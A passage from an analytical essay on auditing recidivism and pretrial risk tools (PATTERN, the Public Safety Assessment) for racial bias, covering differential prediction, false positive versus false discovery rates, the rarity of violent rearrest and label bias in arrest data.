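| Native American men, violent | +1.7 | +0.2 (ns) | +0.2 (ns) | −0.1 (ns) | +1.4 (ns) |

The reversal is well established for Black men. The violent scale underpredicted their recidivism in every group of releases, by 4 to 5 points, with p-values of 0.001 or less. The general scale showed no clear error in the first group and overpredicted more in each later one. By 2019 the two errors were about the same size when measured as odds ratios. Black men had 29% lower odds of general recidivism than white men with the same general score, and 46% higher odds of violent recidivism than white men with the same violent score.

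The general scale consistently overpredicts for Black women, by a large margin. The evidence that the violent scale underpredicts for them is weaker. All five estimates point in that direction, but only three are significant, and the 2019 comparison includes only 87 Black and 92 white women with a violent rearrest.

No other group shows a clear reversal. The summary lists Native American men as underpredicted on a violent scale, but the general scale underpredicted for them by far more. For Hispanic men, the violent scale was close to neutral until 2019, when a small underprediction appeared. For Asian men, the error on the violent scale was usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

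The executive summary of the 2023 review mentions the overprediction on the general scales but leaves out the underprediction on the violent scale, so readers can easily miss it.

### Which audit measures reverse

Differential prediction is one way to compare groups. The next table gives several measures for men released in 2019, treating those rated medium or high risk as flagged.

| | General scale: Black | General scale: white | Violent scale: Black | Violent scale: white |
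|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50.0% | 43.2% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
| Share flagged | 59.1% | 38.0% | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% | 47% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% | 19% | 28% |
| PPV | 66% | 72% | 36% | 27% |
| AUC | 0.753 | 0.799 | 0.744 | 0.790 |

On both the general and violent recidivism scales, PATTERN flagged Black men who did not reoffend much more often than white men who did not reoffend, so an audit of false positive rates would find the same problem with either outcome. AUC was also about 0.05 lower for Black men on each scale, which means PATTERN ranked their risk less accurately.

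PPV does reverse between the two outcomes, since a general flag was correct less often for Black men than for white men, while a violent flag was correct more often for Black men. An auditor could therefore cite the same review to report either that PATTERN overstates Black men's risk or that it understates it.

The 2022 change in cut-offs altered some of these figures but not the scores. On the general scale, the false positive rates were 50% for Black men and 24% for white men among those released in 2017, who were classified with the old cut-offs. They were 39% and 19% among those released in 2018, who were classified with the new ones. The gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 20, and the ratio stayed at about two. Changing the cut-offs can't improve differential prediction, because the test for it uses scores, not risk levels.

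### Why the errors have opposite signs

The reviews test each scale only on its own outcome, so they can't separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the weights. But their published counts make it possible to partly separate the two. The table divides men into three classes, on the assumption that everyone with a violent rearrest also counts as a general recidivist.

| Men | 2014–15: Black | 2014–15: white | 2019: Black | 2019: white |
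|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent rearrest | 23% | 11% | 25% | 13% |
| Only a non-violent rearrest or a return to custody | 32% | 29% | 25% | 30% |
| Neither | 45% | 60% | 50% | 57% |

The racial gap in violent rearrest stayed at about 12 percentage points. The gap in general recidivism fell from 15 points to 7, because the share of Black men with only non-violent recidivism dropped while the same share among white men hardly changed. By 2019 Black men were less likely than white men to have only non-violent recidivism.

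This explains much of the growth in error on the men's general scale. The developers fitted PATTERN's weights to people released between 2009 and 2013, and those weights fit Black and white men about equally well in 2014 and 2015. Rearrest patterns then changed while the weights stayed the same. The 2023 review also suggests that changing arrest rates may have contributed, but it notes that they can't fully explain the result for Black women, for whom the general scale overpredicted even in the data used to build it.

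**Policing of minor offenses** could push the general scale's error in either direction. If police arrest Black men more readily for minor offenses after release, those men will have more rearrests than white men with the same score, and the scale will underpredict for them. If police did so before prison, Black men will have longer records than white men for the same conduct, and the scale will overpredict for them. The reviews found overprediction, so the main explanation could be heavier policing before prison but not after release.

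The item weights fit that account. Black men released in 2019 scored an average of 13.0 points higher than white men on the general scale. Based on the published share of men in each category, criminal history accounts for about 6.6 of those points, or half the gap. On the violent scale, the gap was 8.4 points, and criminal history accounts for about 2.5 of them, or 30%. If extra policing had inflated Black men's criminal histories, the general scale would be affected much more. But the same figures would appear if the records were accurate and criminal history was less predictive for Black men than for white men. The reviews don't publish results that could distinguish between these explanations.

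The violent scale may have underpredicted for Black men simply because their rate of violent rearrest was nearly twice that of white men. Any score captures only part of what makes some people riskier than others. When one group has a higher rate of the outcome, some of the difference usually remains among people with the same score, even if arrest records are accurate and the items are fair, so some underprediction is to be expected. The general scale's overprediction for Black men is more surprising, because they also had the higher rate of general recidivism.

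Differences in real offending may therefore account for the violent result, if violent rearrests are a fair record of violence. They may not be, because the Bureau's definition for PATTERN counts weapons offenses as violent, along with homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault and "other violent" offenses. Police often find illegal guns by stopping and searching people, so weapons arrests may depend on where police patrol. If weapons arrests make up a large part of Black men's violent rearrests, some of the apparent underprediction could come from policing. Publishing the test results without weapons arrests would help settle this.

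Returns to federal custody, such as for breaking a supervision rule, count only toward general recidivism. A racial difference in how often officers send people back would therefore affect only the general scale.

For Native Americans, the 2021 review offers a different explanation. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly didn't have to send arrest information to the national law enforcement network. People arrested there could enter prison with incomplete records and too few criminal history points, so both scales would rate their risk too low. Federal courts also handle serious crimes on tribal land that state courts would handle elsewhere, so Native American prisoners in the federal system may differ from other federal prisoners in ways the scales don't measure.

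### A probation tool with a different result

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment for people under supervision in the community. In a 2016 study of about 34,000 people, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp tested whether it predicted any arrest and violent arrest differently for Black and white people. They gave particular weight to violent arrest because they thought police discretion affected it less than arrest for minor crimes.

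According to the National Institute of Justice's 2021 review, Skeem and Lowenkamp found no significant differences between Black and white people matched on other characteristics. Without matching, they found that the tool overestimated white people's risk of any arrest, a difference in the opposite direction to PATTERN's.

PATTERN's reversal therefore may not hold for other tools, even within the federal system. PATTERN and the probation tool use different items, and people under supervision in the community differ from people just leaving prison. The probation tool didn't overpredict general recidivism for Black people, so using a general outcome doesn't always lead to overprediction for them.

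### Why correcting one scale need not correct the other

The reviewers tried to remove differential prediction by changing PATTERN's weights. They found the item that contributed most to the error, adjusted its points, and repeated this with the remaining items. This reduced the error for some comparisons, but the 2021 review concludes that the method isn't workable with five racial and ethnic groups. An item's points apply to everyone, so a change that lowers Black men's general scores may also lower those of Native American men, whom the scale already rates too low.

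The rule for combining the scales causes a separate problem. Of the men released in 2019 who were above the cutoff on the general scale, 86% were also above the cutoff on the violent scale. Lowering the general scores alone wouldn't earn those 86% extra credit.

For Black men, correcting both scales could leave the final risk level unchanged. Judging by how much each point raises the odds, in 2019 the general scale overstated Black men's risk by roughly 6 points compared with white men who had the same scores, and the violent scale understated it by roughly 5. A Black man who scores 42 on the general scale (medium) and 22 on the violent scale (low) would have corrected scores of 36 (low) and 27 (medium). Both scores would then indicate the same risk as they do for white men, but his final level would still be medium.

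Adding or subtracting points by race, or using separate scales for each group, would also raise constitutional questions about equal protection. The Bureau has instead been looking at the outcome, and in September 2023 it announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley to collect data on reconviction. The National Institute of Justice hopes these data might reduce some of the differential prediction. Whether they would do so on both scales depends on how often arrests lead to convictions in each group, for violent and for non-violent charges.

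## Pretrial tools and the rarity of violent rearrest

PATTERN's reviewers follow people for three years after prison, and about 19% of men are rearrested for a violent offense in that time. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) covers only the period between an arrest and the end of the case, which may last a few weeks. About 5% of released felony defendants in New Mexico are charged with a new violent offense during that period, so audits there include few violent cases.

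As of June 2026, dozens of US jurisdictions gave judges the PSA, according to *Triage Score* (2026). New Mexico makes a good case study because researchers at the state's university have tested the tool there three times. Each defendant gets a new-arrest score from 1 to 6 and may also get a violence flag.

### Three validations in New Mexico

*Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study, Report in Brief* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) examined 10,289 felony cases from July 2017 to March 2020 in the county that includes Albuquerque. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) extended the period to June 2023 and examined 22,387 cases. Because the new period includes the old one, the second study's similar results don't independently confirm the first's.

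In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) set out to test the PSA across the state. They had 53,268 cases from six judicial districts but were left with 10,872, because the jail records were reliable enough only in the First District (around Santa Fe) and the Thirteenth (Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia counties).

| | Bernalillo, 2021 | Bernalillo, 2024 | Two districts, 2025 |
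|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 19.0% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| New violent charge | 4.7% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Violent charge, no flag | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Violent charge, flag | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| AUC, new-arrest score | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.678 |
| AUC, violence flag | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.584 |

The 2021 rates by flag are calculated from the AUC and the number of flags, and the 2025 base rates are calculated from the published rates by score and by district. The next table shows the share of people with any new charge at each new-arrest score.

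| New-arrest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo, 2024 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 30.2% |
| Two districts, 2025 | 8.0% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |

Both parts of the tool separate people by risk. Flagged defendants were two to three times as likely as unflagged ones to have a new violent charge, but about nine in ten flagged defendants had none.

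The 2025 figures are less certain than the others. Severson and colleagues describe their sample as released defendants, but their summary table lists only 83.4% as released. If the rest stayed in jail, they had no chance to commit a crime in the community, and the true rates among released people would be higher. The researchers also compared the courts' outcome records with their own searches, and the two disagreed about violent charges in 4.3% of cases. That is a large discrepancy given that only 5.7% of defendants had a violent charge.

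### Why the violence flag looks weaker than the score

In all three studies, the violence flag had a clearly lower AUC than the new-arrest score. Most of the gap comes from the flag having only two values, so the gap is weak evidence that violence is harder to predict.

AUC is calculated from pairs of people, one who had the outcome and one who didn't, with a tie counting as half a success. With a flag, a pair ties when both people are flagged or neither is. In the 2024 data, only the person with the violent charge was flagged in about 26% of pairs, and only the other person was flagged in 11%. The remaining 63% were ties, so the AUC was 0.57.

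Severson and Ferguson also tested the violence points before they were converted into a yes-or-no flag. The AUC rose to 0.623, close to the 0.636 for the new-arrest score. They suggest showing judges the points instead of the flag.

We can also see the effect by turning the new-arrest score into a flag too, counting scores of 5 and 6 as flagged. The published counts allow this for both later studies.

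| | 2024: score of 5–6, any charge | 2024: violence flag, violent charge | 2025: score of 5–6, any charge | 2025: violence flag, violent charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 68% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| PPV | 30% | 9% | 37% | 13% |

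Once both are flags, they are about equally informative. The large difference in PPV comes from the base rates.

The researchers also attribute the flag's low AUC to the rarity of violence, arguing that it leaves too few violent cases to train a model on. That can't be the explanation here, because the PSA's points were fixed before any of these studies began. Rarity makes the estimated AUC less certain but doesn't lower it.

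### What the studies could say about race and sex

Ferguson and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in AUC by race. The violence flag's AUC was 0.619 for Native American, 0.576 for white, 0.558 for Hispanic and 0.543 for Black defendants. But the sample had only 713 Black defendants, and at the county's average rate, about 34 of them would have had a violent charge. The 95% margin of error on their AUC is therefore roughly 0.08, so the true figure could have been anywhere from worse than chance to as high as the Native American group's.

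By 2024 the sample had more than doubled, and the order of the groups was the same. The table shows results for the violence flag except in rows labeled otherwise.

| | Hispanic | White | Native American | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,170 | 7,169 | 1,782 | 1,690 | 16,648 | 5,599 |
| Any new charge | 19.6% | 19.5% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 20.2% | 16.6% |
| New violent charge | 5.0% | 4.1% | about 5.6% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
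| AUC, new-arrest score | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.629 | 0.642 |
| AUC, flag | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.626 | 0.530 | 0.568 | 0.570 |
| Odds ratio, flag | 1.96 | 2.90 | 3.01 | 1.37 | 2.09 | 2.79 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 13% | 25% | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 73% | 70% | 49% | 71% | 68% | 76% |
| PPV | 8% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

The last three rows are calculated from the published AUCs and odds ratios. Write $s$ for the share flagged among people with a violent charge and $q$ for the false positive rate. For a yes-or-no flag,

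$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1+s-q}{2}, \qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{s(1-q)}{q(1-s)}.$$

For Black defendants, an AUC of 0.530 means that $s$ is 6 percentage points higher than $q$, and the odds ratio of 1.37 then gives $s=29\%$ and $q=23\%$. The method seems reliable, since applying it to men and women gives about 3,780 flags in total, and the actual number was 3,785. The violent rate for Native American defendants is also an estimate, based on the width of their odds ratio's confidence interval.

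The false positive rates differ far more than the AUCs do. Among people with no new violent charge, the PSA flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants, a gap of about nine standard errors, but the PPVs were almost equal. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over the same combination of results in Broward County. An audit that reports only AUC would not show this pattern.

**How sure anyone can be about the flag.** Severson and Ferguson warn that the flag may do no better than chance for Black defendants, because the 99% confidence interval for their AUC runs from 0.471 to 0.589. The estimate rests on about 108 people with a violent charge, of whom the PSA flagged about 31. The false negative rate of 71% therefore has this 95% confidence interval:

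$$0.71 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times 0.29}{108}} = 0.71 \pm 0.09.$$

The flag may have missed between 62% and 80% of Black defendants with a new violent charge. An interval that includes chance doesn't prove that the flag is useless. The underlying violence points had an AUC of 0.578 for Black defendants, and the lower bound of the interval was just above 0.5.

Severson and Ferguson conclude from overlapping intervals that the groups don't differ significantly, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between groups is significant. The flag's odds ratios for Black and white defendants (1.37 and 2.90) differ by about 2.9 standard errors, which would be significant at the 1% level in a single test. This result calls for some caution because four groups make six possible pairs and some people appear in more than one case, but it is still fairly good evidence that the flag is less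 informative to judges about Black defendants than about white ones. There is no such evidence for the new-arrest score.

Severson and Ferguson's 2024 study also provides a rough test of differential prediction. Its regressions included race, sex, time in jail and time in the community. Black and white defendants with the same new-arrest score had nearly equal odds of a new charge. But among defendants with the same flag status, Black defendants had about 42% higher odds of a new violent charge than white defendants, a difference of at least 2.7 standard errors.

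The flag therefore underpredicted violence for Black defendants relative to white ones, as PATTERN's violent scale did for Black men. This may be partly because a two-value flag leaves more of any group difference unexplained than a six-point score does. The new-arrest score overpredicted arrests for Native American defendants relative to white defendants, by about 24% in odds. The violence estimate for Native American defendants was in the opposite direction but too uncertain to rely on.

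Severson and colleagues (2025) could not run any of these tests by race because the records lacked race or ethnicity for 64.6% of the sample. They identified only 78 Black defendants and 275 Native American defendants. At the sample's overall rate, only about four of the Black defendants and 16 of the Native American defendants would have had a violent charge.

More complete records of race would help, but only if the missing data don't depend on factors such as the court or the charge. If they do, the people with a recorded race could differ from everyone else. The researchers did compare the sexes. The violence flag had an AUC of 0.588 for men and 0.557 for women, and the new-arrest score had an AUC of 0.672 for men and 0.663 for women.

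### A "false-positive rate" of 71%, 93% or 3%

The rarity of violence matters most when someone proposes to jail people because of a prediction. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) tested such proposals in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, using data on 15,134 felony defendants released in Bernalillo County between July 2017 and June 2021. A rebuttable presumption treats certain defendants as dangerous unless the defence shows otherwise. For each proposed presumption, the researchers counted how many of the released defendants who met its criteria had new charges.

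The most accurate criteria Moore and colleagues found came from the PSA. Of the 453 released defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 and a violence flag, 323 had no new charge, 79 had only a non-violent charge, 21 had a violent misdemeanor charge and 30 (7%) had a violent felony charge. Moore and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" of 71%, which is the share of these defendants with no new charge.

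That 71% is a false discovery share. The outcome is any new charge, so someone rearrested for shoplifting counts as a correct prediction of danger. The results for the same 453 people are very different with a narrower outcome or with the usual denominator for a false positive rate.

| Outcome | Flagged people with it | PPV | False discovery share | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
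| Any new charge | 130 | 29% | 71% | 2.6% | 95% |
| Any violent charge | 51 | 11% | 89% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Violent felony | 30 | 7% | 93% | 2.9% | 93% |

If the purpose of detention is to prevent violent felonies, 93% of these people would be jailed unnecessarily. Detaining them would mean holding about 15 people for each one who would have been charged with a violent felony, and it would still miss 425 of the 455 released defendants who went on to face such a charge. The standard false positive rate is only about 3% because the rule flags so few people, so quoting that figure alone would make the rule sound far more accurate than it is.

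The choice of outcome can also change whether a policy seems worthwhile. Moore and colleagues point out that if failing to prevent a crime is ten times as bad as detaining someone needlessly, a policy breaks even at a false discovery share of about 91%, or a rearrest rate of 9.1%. By that standard, detaining the 453 people would be justified if any violent charge counts, but not if only violent felonies do. Both conclusions are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the violent felony rate runs from about 5% to 9%, close to the break-even rate.

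A similar reversal appears when the rule depends on the current charge. Of the 5,986 people originally charged with a violent felony, 14% had any new charge, compared with 18% of all released defendants. But 6.7% had a new violent charge, compared with 5.0% overall. A law that presumed these people dangerous would do worse than picking defendants at random at preventing crime in general, but a little better at preventing violence.

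*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) uses "false positive" as Moore and colleagues do. It reports that, among released defendants in Kentucky, 20% of those with a PSA score of 5 and 26% of those with a score of 6 had new criminal activity, and 3% and 4% had new violent activity. From these numbers it derives a "false positive rate" of up to 97% for violence, which is again a false discovery share. It also argues that releasing everyone would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the PSA. This criticism is weak because accuracy is a poor measure for uncommon outcomes.

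The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* quotes a similar argument, that a tool built for maximum accuracy would predict that nobody will be violent before trial. Desmarais and colleagues, replying to critics who call violence too rare to predict, say that pretrial tools predict it much better than chance. The New Mexico results partly support both sides. The flag has some predictive value for violence, but its AUC of 0.57 or 0.58 is not much better than chance. Its likelihood ratio is also well below the value of about 20 that a flag would need to be right half the time.

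### How serious the new charges are

"Any violent charge" is a broad category. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), in *Criminal Justice Policy Review*, points out that many pretrial studies count everything from petty misdemeanors to high-level felonies as one outcome. It uses data on more than 15,000 felony defendants released in New Mexico between July 2017 and July 2021. In a 2024 talk of the same title, on 15,000 defendants in Albuquerque, Moore reported that new arrests for high-level felonies were very rare and argued that judges need more than vague labels like "high risk". *Examining the Patterns of Pretrial Rearrest in a Large Southeastern County* (2024) notes that few studies have explored what people are rearrested for before trial.

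The numbers shrink quickly in Severson and Ferguson's larger Bernalillo sample. They classified each person by the most serious new charge. The last two columns show the counts expected among 1,690 people, the number of Black defendants in the sample, based on the overall rates and an assumed false negative rate of 70%.

| Outcome | People | Base rate | Expected in a group of 1,690 | Margin of error on the false negative rate |
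|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 4,307 | 19.2% | 325 | ±5 points |
| Any violent charge | 1,074 | 4.8% | 81 | ±10 points |
| Violent felony | 671 | 3.0% | 51 | ±13 points |
| Violent felony, first to third degree | 331 | 1.5% | 25 | ±18 points |
| Violent felony, first or second degree | 108 | 0.5% | 8 | ±32 points |

Nearly two in five of the violent charges were misdemeanors. An auditor studying the most serious crimes has good reason to exclude misdemeanors, but can then learn almost nothing about whether the tool misses serious crimes equally often in each racial group, because so few cases remain. Six years of data from Albuquerque would yield about eight first- or second-degree violent felony cases for a group of this size.

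The PSA also separates people less well by their risk of serious new charges than by their risk of minor ones. Its release recommendation depends on the new-arrest score and the score for failing to appear in court, but not on the violence flag. Between the least and most restrictive recommendations, the share of people with any new charge more than tripled, from 9% to 30%, while the share with a first-, second- or third-degree felony charge, violent or not, slightly more than doubled, from 1.6% to 3.6%. Even with the most restrictive recommendation, about 70% of people had no new charge, and most of those with one faced a fourth-degree felony or a misdemeanor. Half of all new charges were less serious than the charge the person already faced, and 11% were more serious.

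Severity categories are also imperfect because they depend on what prosecutors decide to charge. Similar fights can lead to a misdemeanor charge in one case and a felony charge in another. If prosecutors treat similar conduct differently by race, narrowing the outcome to felonies could add a new source of label bias. Publishing counts by group and severity level would at least let readers see whether a result depends on the auditor's choice of cutoff.

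### Outcomes exist only for released defendants

Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, so all these results describe only the defendants whom judges chose to release or whom prosecutors didn't try to detain. In the 2021 study, the release rate was 69%.

This probably makes the PSA look worse than it is. Suppose two men both have a score of 6 and a flag, and one has also threatened to kill a witness. The judge detains the man who made the threat and releases the other, so the more dangerous man never enters the data. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the PSA could rank all defendants well but rank those whom judges release only moderately well.

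The size of the error depends on how many detained defendants would have faced a violent charge if released. If judges released 69% of flagged defendants and 8.7% of these had a violent charge, the detained defendants might have been twice as likely to face one, which would make the PPV for all flagged defendants 11%. If every detained defendant would have faced one, the PPV would still be only 37%. This upper limit would be higher if judges released flagged people less often than others, as seems likely. At a release rate of 50%, the limit would be 54%.

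In 1,411 close cases in Moore and colleagues' data, prosecutors asked judges to detain the defendant and the judges refused. Of these defendants, 7.1% had a new violent charge, compared with 5.0% of all released defendants, and 78% had no new charge of any kind. They were only slightly riskier than average, even though prosecutors had considered them dangerous. But judges granted roughly half of such requests, and the people they detained may have been much more dangerous than those they released.

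Supervision can also hide some of the risk. Judges usually followed the PSA's recommendations, which call for closer monitoring of people with higher scores. If monitoring prevents crime, it lowers the rearrest rate most among the people the tool rated riskiest.

These problems can also distort group comparisons. If judges were more likely to detain Black defendants who seemed dangerous than white defendants who seemed equally dangerous, the flagged Black defendants left in the data would be a safer group than the flagged white defendants. The flag would then look less informative for Black defendants, as it did in 2024, even if it worked equally well for both groups. Release rates by race and flag status would show whether this explanation is plausible.

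## Whether violent arrests measure offending more fairly than other arrests

Auditors can't observe what detained people would have done if released. They also miss many crimes by people who are free, because most crimes never lead to an arrest. If the missing crimes are spread unevenly across groups, this label bias can mislead auditors about which group the tool disadvantages.

Auditors who prefer violent rearrest argue that it has less label bias than rearrest for any offense. People rarely report drug possession to the police, so drug arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol and whom they search. A robbery victim can call from any neighborhood, and officers have less freedom to ignore the call. Skeem and Lowenkamp gave violent arrest extra weight for this reason in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, their test of the federal probation tool.

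*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) presents the evidence usually cited for treating violent arrests as a fairer measure. Black people make up roughly the same share of violent offenders described in victim surveys as of people arrested for violence. Several studies of police records also found lower arrest rates for Black violent offenders than for white ones. But the chance of arrest may still vary by city and type of violence, so these averages may not apply to the people and places a particular audit covers.

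### How a biased outcome can hide or create a disparity

Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, examined a tool that predicts felony rearrest to help choose which defendants can join a supervised release program before trial. To show how using rearrest as the outcome could mislead an auditor, they imagined that half of Black defendants and half of white defendants commit a serious crime before trial, but police arrest all of the Black offenders and only half of the white ones.

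In that world, a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would flag 50% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. An audit against rearrest would show no errors for either group, although the groups offend equally often. If a tool instead flagged exactly the people who go on to offend, the same audit would show a disparity, wrongly counting many mistakes about white defendants, because half of the white offenders are never arrested.

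| | Tool predicts rearrest perfectly: Black | Tool predicts rearrest perfectly: white | Tool predicts offending perfectly: Black | Tool predicts offending perfectly: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate, using rearrest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| PPV, using rearrest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| False negative rate, using actual offending | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

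Real tools are much less accurate, but the same arithmetic applies. Write $a$ for the chance that someone who offends has an arrest for it, and suppose that within each group this chance is the same for flagged and unflagged offenders. Then

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{measured}} = a \times \text{PPV}_{\text{true}}.$$

The outcome rate shrinks by the same factor at every score, so a difference in $a$ between groups directly distorts tests of calibration and differential prediction. The false negative rate doesn't change, because arrested offenders are then a representative sample of all offenders. The false positive rate rises somewhat, because offenders who aren't arrested are counted as not having the outcome.

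The assumption about flagged and unflagged offenders is strong, because many tools count past arrests and so tend to give higher scores to people whose offenses police usually detect. When they do, the false negative rate is also misleading, as it is for the tool that predicts rearrest perfectly.

Lum and Shah couldn't tell how closely New York resembled their example, but they had reason to worry. The tool's data came from arrests in the first half of 2009, during the peak years of the city's stop-and-frisk policy. A court later found that police had applied the policy in a racially discriminatory way. Drug crimes made up 30% of the felony arrests and weapons possession another 9%. In Manhattan, the data contain 4.51 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 white residents. For felony weapons possession, the figures are 1.43 and 0.09. Both rates are about 16 times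 as high for Black residents, and the data can't be used to determine how much of the difference comes from conduct and how much from enforcement.

The weapons arrests also matter for violent rearrest because PATTERN's definition of violence includes weapons offenses. A narrower definition would exclude them but wouldn't remove every effect of street policing. Violent crimes accounted for 12.9% of stop-and-frisk arrests, although some of those stops may have followed a victim's report.

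### Arrest rates for violence in police records

Fogliato and colleagues studied nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. The records come from the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which includes incidents that end without an arrest. The researchers kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

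Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. This difference is in the opposite direction to the one in Lum and Shah's example. Arrest rates differed most for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), followed by simple assault (57% against 43%). The differences were small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

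Much of the difference comes from geography. Police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults in Detroit and 43% in the rest of Michigan. Black and white offenders within the city had similar arrest rates, but Detroit accounted for 36% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 2% of those with white offenders. Even if arrest rates did not differ by race inside or outside Detroit, these figures would produce statewide arrest rates of about 35% for Black offenders and 43% for white offenders. That accounts for about 8 points of Michigan's 14-point gap.

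Some difference remained within states and cities. The average gap within a state was 6 percentage points for each kind of assault, 11 for robbery, and 2 for rape and murder. Across 14 large cities, the gap for simple assault averaged 4 points.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records contain too little information about cooperation to show which matters more. If police neglect is the cause, a lower arrest rate for Black offenders is hardly evidence of fair policing, since most of their victims are also Black.

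The differences between places may matter more for risk tools than the average difference between races. Police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults in and around Nashville but 26% in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black. Someone who commits an assault in Nashville is therefore about twice as likely to count as a violent recidivist as someone who commits one in Memphis. A tool fitted to both cities would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis.

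The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race by controlling for the circumstances of each crime. White robbery offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest than Black ones, while the difference for assaults was 3% or 4%. But the estimates changed, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers gave more weight to particular kinds of incident, so a single figure for the effect of race on arrest is unreliable.

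### Adding the crimes that police never recorded

NIBRS covers only crimes that police know about. Fogliato and colleagues cite estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The records also leave out some cases that police judged unfounded, don't show which arrests were wrongful, and don't link crimes by the same person. Most Hispanic people are recorded as white, so a comparison of Black and white offenders partly reflects differences between Black and Hispanic ones.

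Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) tried to fill the largest of these gaps in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes*. They used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of US households about crimes against them and whether the police found out. They estimated how the chance of reporting depends on the type of crime, any injury, the relationship between victim and offender, and other factors. They then applied these estimates to each NIBRS incident, so an incident with a 25% chance of being reported stands for four crimes, three of them unknown to police.

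| Incidents with one offender | Police know of the crime: Black / white | Arrests per known crime: Black / white | Arrests per crime committed: Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense | 21% / 19% | 22% / 24% | 5% / 5% |
| Robbery | 55% / 51% | 17% / 33% | 9% / 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% / 60% | 40% / 56% | 25% / 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% / 45% | 38% / 50% | 18% / 22% |

Overall, 17% of violent crimes by Black offenders and 21% of those by white offenders led to an arrest. The standard errors are 5 and 7 percentage points, so these totals alone are weak evidence of a difference. After controls for the circumstances of the crime, white offenders had 23% higher odds of arrest for robbery, but there was no clear difference for the other offenses.

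The chance of arrest varies much more by offense than by race. An aggravated assault is at least five times as likely to lead to an arrest as a sex offense. A tool that predicts "any violent arrest" will therefore tend to underestimate the risk posed by people whose violence is sexual, whatever their race.

These figures are also chances of arrest per crime, while an audit counts people who are rearrested. If a Black offender has a 17% chance of arrest for each violent crime and a white offender has a 21% chance, and the chances are independent, their risks of at least one arrest after five crimes are 61% and 69%. The ratio of the white offender's risk to the Black offender's falls from 1.24 for one crime to 1.14 for five. Violent rearrest therefore captures a larger share of people who offend often than of people who offend once.

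Other sources mostly suggest that racial differences in arrests for violence are small. The 2023 paper cites a survey of jail inmates from the 1970s and a long-running study of serious juvenile offenders, neither of which found a racial disparity in arrests. But it also cites reviews of a wider range of studies, which found that arrest is more likely when the suspect is Black.

### Comparing arrests with victims' descriptions

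Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They therefore argue that accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor measure of the cost of making a tool fairer. Their claim about crime data is too strong for violence, because victims usually see the offender. In 2018, victims could give the offender's race or ethnicity in 86% of violent incidents.

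In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, Beck (2021) compared these descriptions with national arrest figures. He counted Hispanic people separately from Black and white people and included crimes with several offenders. He left out murder because the survey relies on living victims. Serious violence here means rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

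| | Share of offenders victims described | Share in crimes police knew about | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violence: Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| All violence: white | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| All violence: Hispanic | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Serious violence: Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Serious violence: white | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Serious violence: Hispanic | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

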